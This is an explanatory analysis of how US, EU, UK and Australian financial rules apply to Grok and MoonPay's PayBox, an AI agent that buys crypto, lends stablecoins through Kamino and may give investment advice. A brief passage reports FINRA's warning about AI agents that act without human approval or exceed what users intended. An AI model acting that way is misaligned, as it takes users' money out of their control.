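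On 13 April, SEC staff described when a company can offer an interface for self-custodial wallets without registering as a broker. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) called this the clearest acknowledgment so far that such software is not, by itself, a broker. A federal judge had already dismissed the SEC's claim, in 2024, that Coinbase acted as a broker by offering a self-custodial wallet.

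The staff statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026), covers only crypto assets that are securities, such as a token representing a company's shares. It describes software that turns a user's choices, such as the token, amount and price, into commands for the blockchain. The user's wallet then signs and sends them. Among other conditions, the company must:

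- let users change any default settings
- avoid encouraging particular trades
- let users see other ways to carry out a trade, if there are any, without calling one the "best price"
- use software that follows objective rules, which it has disclosed in advance and others can verify
- charge a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the product or trading venue

Grok would have trouble meeting the fourth condition, because nobody can fully specify in advance how a language model will interpret a request. It might also break the third by telling a user which exchange is cheapest. The statement generally doesn't cover companies that route orders, execute transactions or have access to users' funds, which is a problem for PayBox because it signs transactions, sometimes without asking the user about each one.

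The statement also assumes that one company provides the interface, whereas Grok and PayBox split the work. SpaceXAI could argue that it only supplies a general-purpose assistant, and MoonPay could argue that it only follows instructions. A company that falls outside the statement isn't necessarily a broker, but it can't rely on the staff's assurance.

That assurance is temporary, because SEC staff will withdraw the statement after five years unless the Commission acts. According to McDermott's *SEC broker-dealer registration for crypto interfaces*, Commissioner Hester Peirce called the statement short-term guidance and wanted a more permanent solution.

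**Derivatives** have their own rules. On 17 March, CFTC staff wrote that they would not recommend action against Phantom, a popular self-custodial wallet, for failing to register as an introducing broker. Introducing brokers bring customers to derivatives markets. Cooley's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application* (2026) notes that the letter also covers some of Phantom's staff. The letter applies only while Phantom passively enables users' trades in CFTC-regulated derivatives, and it doesn't address derivatives on decentralised exchanges, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *What the CFTC’s New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets* (2026).

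MoonPay can't assume the same treatment for PayBox. If it adds the perpetual futures it mentioned in July, the trades might take place on a decentralised exchange. An assistant that decides when to trade would also be hard to describe as passive.

**New US laws.** The GENIUS Act takes effect by 18 January 2027. It regulates companies that issue stablecoins, such as Circle, but doesn't set rules for AI assistants that spend them. It also bans issuers from paying people interest just for holding a stablecoin. The ban doesn't directly apply to Kamino, because its interest comes from borrowers. In April, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed requiring the issuers it supervises to keep identifiable reserves and generally redeem stablecoins within two business days, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Payments Newsletter including Digital Assets & Blockchain, April 2026* (2026).

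Congress has not passed a broader law for crypto markets. The Clarity Act would have divided oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, giving the CFTC most of it. The House passed a version in 2025, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported. It got about 50 of the 60 votes it needed.

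The bill expires on 3 January 2027 if the Senate doesn't pass it first. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) considered passage by then unlikely and expected the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, to write their own version. Senator Cynthia Lummis complained that the bill's opponents had rejected custody standards that would protect customers of crypto exchanges, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Those standards would probably have mattered more to people who use Grok with Coinbase, which holds their crypto, than to PayBox users.

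After the vote, banks and exchanges looked to the SEC and CFTC for answers, as PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) reported. The SEC had already proposed Regulation Crypto Assets on 18 August. It would let new projects raise up to $5 million over four years, and other issuers up to $75 million a year, without registering the offering. WilmerHale points out that the proposal doesn't cover the registration of intermediaries, so it wouldn't settle whether MoonPay or SpaceXAI needs a licence.

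### The European Union

Under MiCA, companies need authorisation to exchange crypto for money, exchange one token for another, pass on customers' orders or hold customers' crypto. Holding crypto includes controlling the "means of access" to it, such as private keys. Ordinary self-custodial wallet software is exempt. As in the US, PayBox's position depends on whether MoonPay can use the key shares without the user.

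MiCA doesn't cover services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, but it can apply when only part of a service is decentralised. A swap on a Solana exchange might qualify for the exemption if a user made it directly, but PayBox stands between the user and the exchange. If a regulator decided that PayBox was receiving and passing on orders, its provider would need authorisation.

Under MiCA, a company outside the EU, such as Launchpad, can serve EU customers without authorisation only if they approach it entirely on their own initiative. Launchpad would find it difficult to rely on that exemption for a product that MoonPay advertises as available worldwide. The group's Dutch authorisation makes it easier for MoonPay to sell crypto in the EU, but it doesn't automatically extend to Launchpad.

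MiCA leaves crypto lending to national law, so a lending service could face different rules in each of the 27 EU member states. It also bans authorised crypto companies from paying interest on e-money tokens, which include USDC. The ban covers any benefit that depends on how long someone holds the token. MoonPay could argue that Kamino's borrowers pay the interest, but a regulator might object to an authorised group advertising that interest.

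### The United Kingdom

The UK's rules on promoting crypto are stricter than its current rules on providing it. Since October 2023, a business that invites or encourages people in the UK to buy crypto has generally had to be authorised by the FCA, have an authorised firm approve the promotion, or hold its own crypto registration. The rules also apply to foreign companies whose promotions can have an effect in the UK, and breaking them can be a crime.

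Promotions must include a prominent risk warning and can't offer bonuses for investing. New customers must answer questions to show that they understand the risks, and must wait at least 24 hours before investing. Grok prepares a purchase within seconds in a chat, which may not leave time for these steps, although MoonPay could carry them out when the customer opens an account.

Whether Grok's own reply counts as a promotion would depend on its wording. "PayBox can swap USDC for SOL" is mostly information, while "SOL is cheap today, so buy some before it goes up" is encouragement to invest. The first statement could become a promotion if MoonPay wrote it to attract customers and placed it in a tool description for Grok to repeat.

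A fuller crypto regime will begin on 25 October 2027. Until then, the main requirement for exchanges is registration under the money-laundering rules. The new regime will cover running a trading platform, dealing in crypto, arranging deals, safeguarding assets and staking. Hogan Lovells reports that companies can apply for authorisation between 30 September 2026 and 28 February 2027. In April, the government published a draft exemption from the dealing and arranging rules for firms that handle stablecoin payments. The exemption might help PayBox when it pays a restaurant, but not when it buys SOL.

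### Australia

In Australia, a company needs a financial services licence if it deals in, or advises on, a "financial product", whether or not that product is a crypto asset. An interest in a shared investment scheme is one example. Companies that exchange crypto for money must also register with AUSTRAC, which enforces anti-money-laundering rules.

The markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), has tested this definition in court against two products from the company Block Earner that paid interest on crypto. Earner paid a fixed rate, while Access connected customers to decentralised lending protocols. In 2024, a judge ruled that Earner was a financial product but Access was not. The Full Federal Court reversed the ruling on Earner in April 2025, and ASIC asked the High Court for permission to appeal.

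ASIC also lost its case against Finder Wallet. Customers of the company's Finder Earn product had bought a stablecoin and lent it to Finder Wallet for interest. ASIC argued that this was a debenture, a kind of debt security. A judge disagreed in 2024, and the Full Federal Court upheld that decision in July 2025.

Of these products, Access is the most like Kamino lending through PayBox, because both connect a customer to a protocol that another group runs. The 2024 ruling on Access therefore helps MoonPay. But courts examine how each product works and how its provider describes it, so the ruling doesn't clear every similar service.

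In October 2025, the Australian regulator ASIC published guidance that treats many stablecoins and yield products as financial products. It agreed not to take action until 30 June 2026 while companies sorted out their licences. That period ended two months before MoonPay added Kamino. In November 2025, the Australian government introduced a bill to license platforms that hold digital assets for their customers. As introduced, the bill would affect PayBox mainly if MoonPay counted as holding its users' tokens.

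### Why is Kamino lending unavailable in all four places?

Grigera Naón and Solana Compass both report the exclusions without giving a reason. The explanation here is an inference from the law.

The most likely reason is that companies can get a licence to sell crypto, but no existing licence clearly fits an AI assistant that connects people to a decentralised lending pool. MoonPay can therefore sell USDC in Paris or New York with some confidence, but offering interest on it there would mean relying on untested legal arguments. By leaving out these markets, MoonPay loses some customers but avoids that risk.

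In the US, the SEC's March interpretation covers staking but has no section on lending, so companies still have to apply older tests. The crypto lender BlockFi paid $100 million in 2022 to settle claims by the SEC and state regulators. The SEC treated its interest accounts as unregistered securities. BlockFi took customers' crypto and decided how to invest it, whereas a Kamino pool sets interest rates by formula. A Kamino vault looks more like BlockFi's product because a manager chooses where the deposits go, so lenders expect to profit from someone else's efforts.

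US law doesn't plainly ban this kind of service, though. Since September 2025, Coinbase has let eligible American customers lend USDC through Morpho, another decentralised protocol. This suggests that MoonPay chose to exclude the US out of caution, although Coinbase is larger and may have better access to regulators or more appetite for a legal fight.

The EU's separate national rules and its ban on interest would discourage a small launch there. In the UK, the promotion rules can't be the whole explanation, because they also apply to buying SOL, which PayBox allows. Lending also raises the question of whether a pool is a "collective investment scheme", a type of fund that companies can rarely market to ordinary consumers. The UK changed the law in January 2025 to clarify that staking is not such a scheme, but it didn't do the same for lending.

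Australia's exclusion is harder to explain, since ASIC had lost in the Full Federal Court over both Earner and Finder Earn. MoonPay may have been waiting for the High Court or wanted to avoid being ASIC's next test case. Kamino may also have asked for the exclusions, or MoonPay may have reused a list of restricted countries from another product.

The exclusions don't necessarily protect people elsewhere. Someone in a country with no rules on crypto lending can use Kamino through PayBox, but may have no regulator to complain to.

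### When does Grok's answer become regulated advice?

Regulators generally distinguish between carrying out an instruction, recommending an investment and managing someone's money. These requests to Grok are examples of each:

| Request | US | EU | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy $100 of SOL" | Not advice | Not advice | Not advice | Not advice |
| "What should I buy?" | Possibly advice if the answer involves securities | Possibly advice under MiCA | Not regulated advice if the answer is SOL | Possibly advice if the answer involves a financial product |
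| "Trade this $1,000 for me" | Possibly investment management if it involves securities | Possibly portfolio management under MiCA | Probably not regulated if it trades only tokens like SOL | May need a licence if it involves financial products |

The first request leaves Grok almost nothing to decide. The rules on selling crypto still apply to MoonPay, but nobody has recommended SOL.

The EU has the clearest rule for the second request. MiCA defines advice as a personalised recommendation to a client about a crypto transaction or service, whether or not the client asked for it. A general explanation of SOL wouldn't qualify. If Grok looked at the user's balance, asked about their savings and told them to put $300 into SOL, the answer would be much closer to advice. An authorised adviser would have to check that the recommendation suited the client. SpaceXAI could reply that Grok's users aren't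 its financial clients and point to the disclaimer in its terms. Those points are useful evidence, but they don't decide the question if Grok does what an adviser does.

US law regulates people who are in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. If Grok recommends buying SOL, the law probably doesn't apply because SOL isn't a security. That changes if Grok recommends a tokenised share or tells the user to sell their stocks and buy SOL, because both are advice about securities. A subscription to Grok might count as compensation, though SpaceXAI could argue that people pay for a general assistant.

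The UK's FCA does not consider answers from general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude to be regulated advice, according to a summary by Hogan Lovells. The FCA added this issue to its annual list of gaps and grey areas in March 2026, and is focusing on whether consumers understand how these answers differ from regulated advice. The summary doesn't list Grok as an example, but Grok is the same kind of product. The FCA was discussing answers to financial questions, so its view doesn't settle how the rules treat an assistant that also places the trade.

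The third request is the most sensitive, because Grok chooses what to buy and when. In the EU, discretionary management of a client's crypto under a mandate needs authorisation. PayBox's autonomous mode doesn't always amount to this. Grok has no investment decisions to make if a user allows it to buy exactly $20 of SOL every Monday, but it makes nearly all of them if told to "grow" $1,000. If a regulator decided that this was portfolio management, SpaceXAI would be the more obvious manager, because Grok picks the trades while MoonPay provides the signing and the limits.

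The SEC staff's statement on interfaces makes a similar distinction. The statement, as reprinted by Markets Media, excludes companies that make investment recommendations, and an interface can't exercise discretion over transactions beyond the functions the statement describes. The first request might fit within the statement if the token were a security, but the other two almost certainly wouldn't.

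### What have regulators said about AI agents?

So far, regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones. The clearest statement of this approach comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, made up of the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators. Hogan Lovells reports that all four agreed in March 2026 that existing UK law covers AI agents. The regulators' paper suggested setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval and protecting consumers from unfair contract terms.

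PayBox already has approval thresholds, but the user sets them. The regulators' paper leaves open whether companies should have to set a minimum requirement, such as approval for every payment above £100. Its point about contract terms is relevant to PayBox's clause that treats any request within the user's limits as authorised. The paper is an early exploration and creates no new duties.

The Treasury is looking at payments by AI agents as part of its payments reforms. The Bank of England is studying when AI agents might trade as a herd, as many did on DX Terminal Pro.

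In the US, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, warned them in December 2025 about AI agents that act without human approval or exceed what the user intended. FINRA's rules bind brokers, so the warning doesn't directly apply to MoonPay or SpaceXAI. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, warned the public in March 2025 about relying on AI tools for investment decisions, partly because public tools aren't subject to the duty authorised advisers have to act in the customer's interest.

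In January 2026, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission both opened investigations into X after people used Grok to create sexualised images of real people. Those cases fall under online safety law and don't concern Grok's financial tools.
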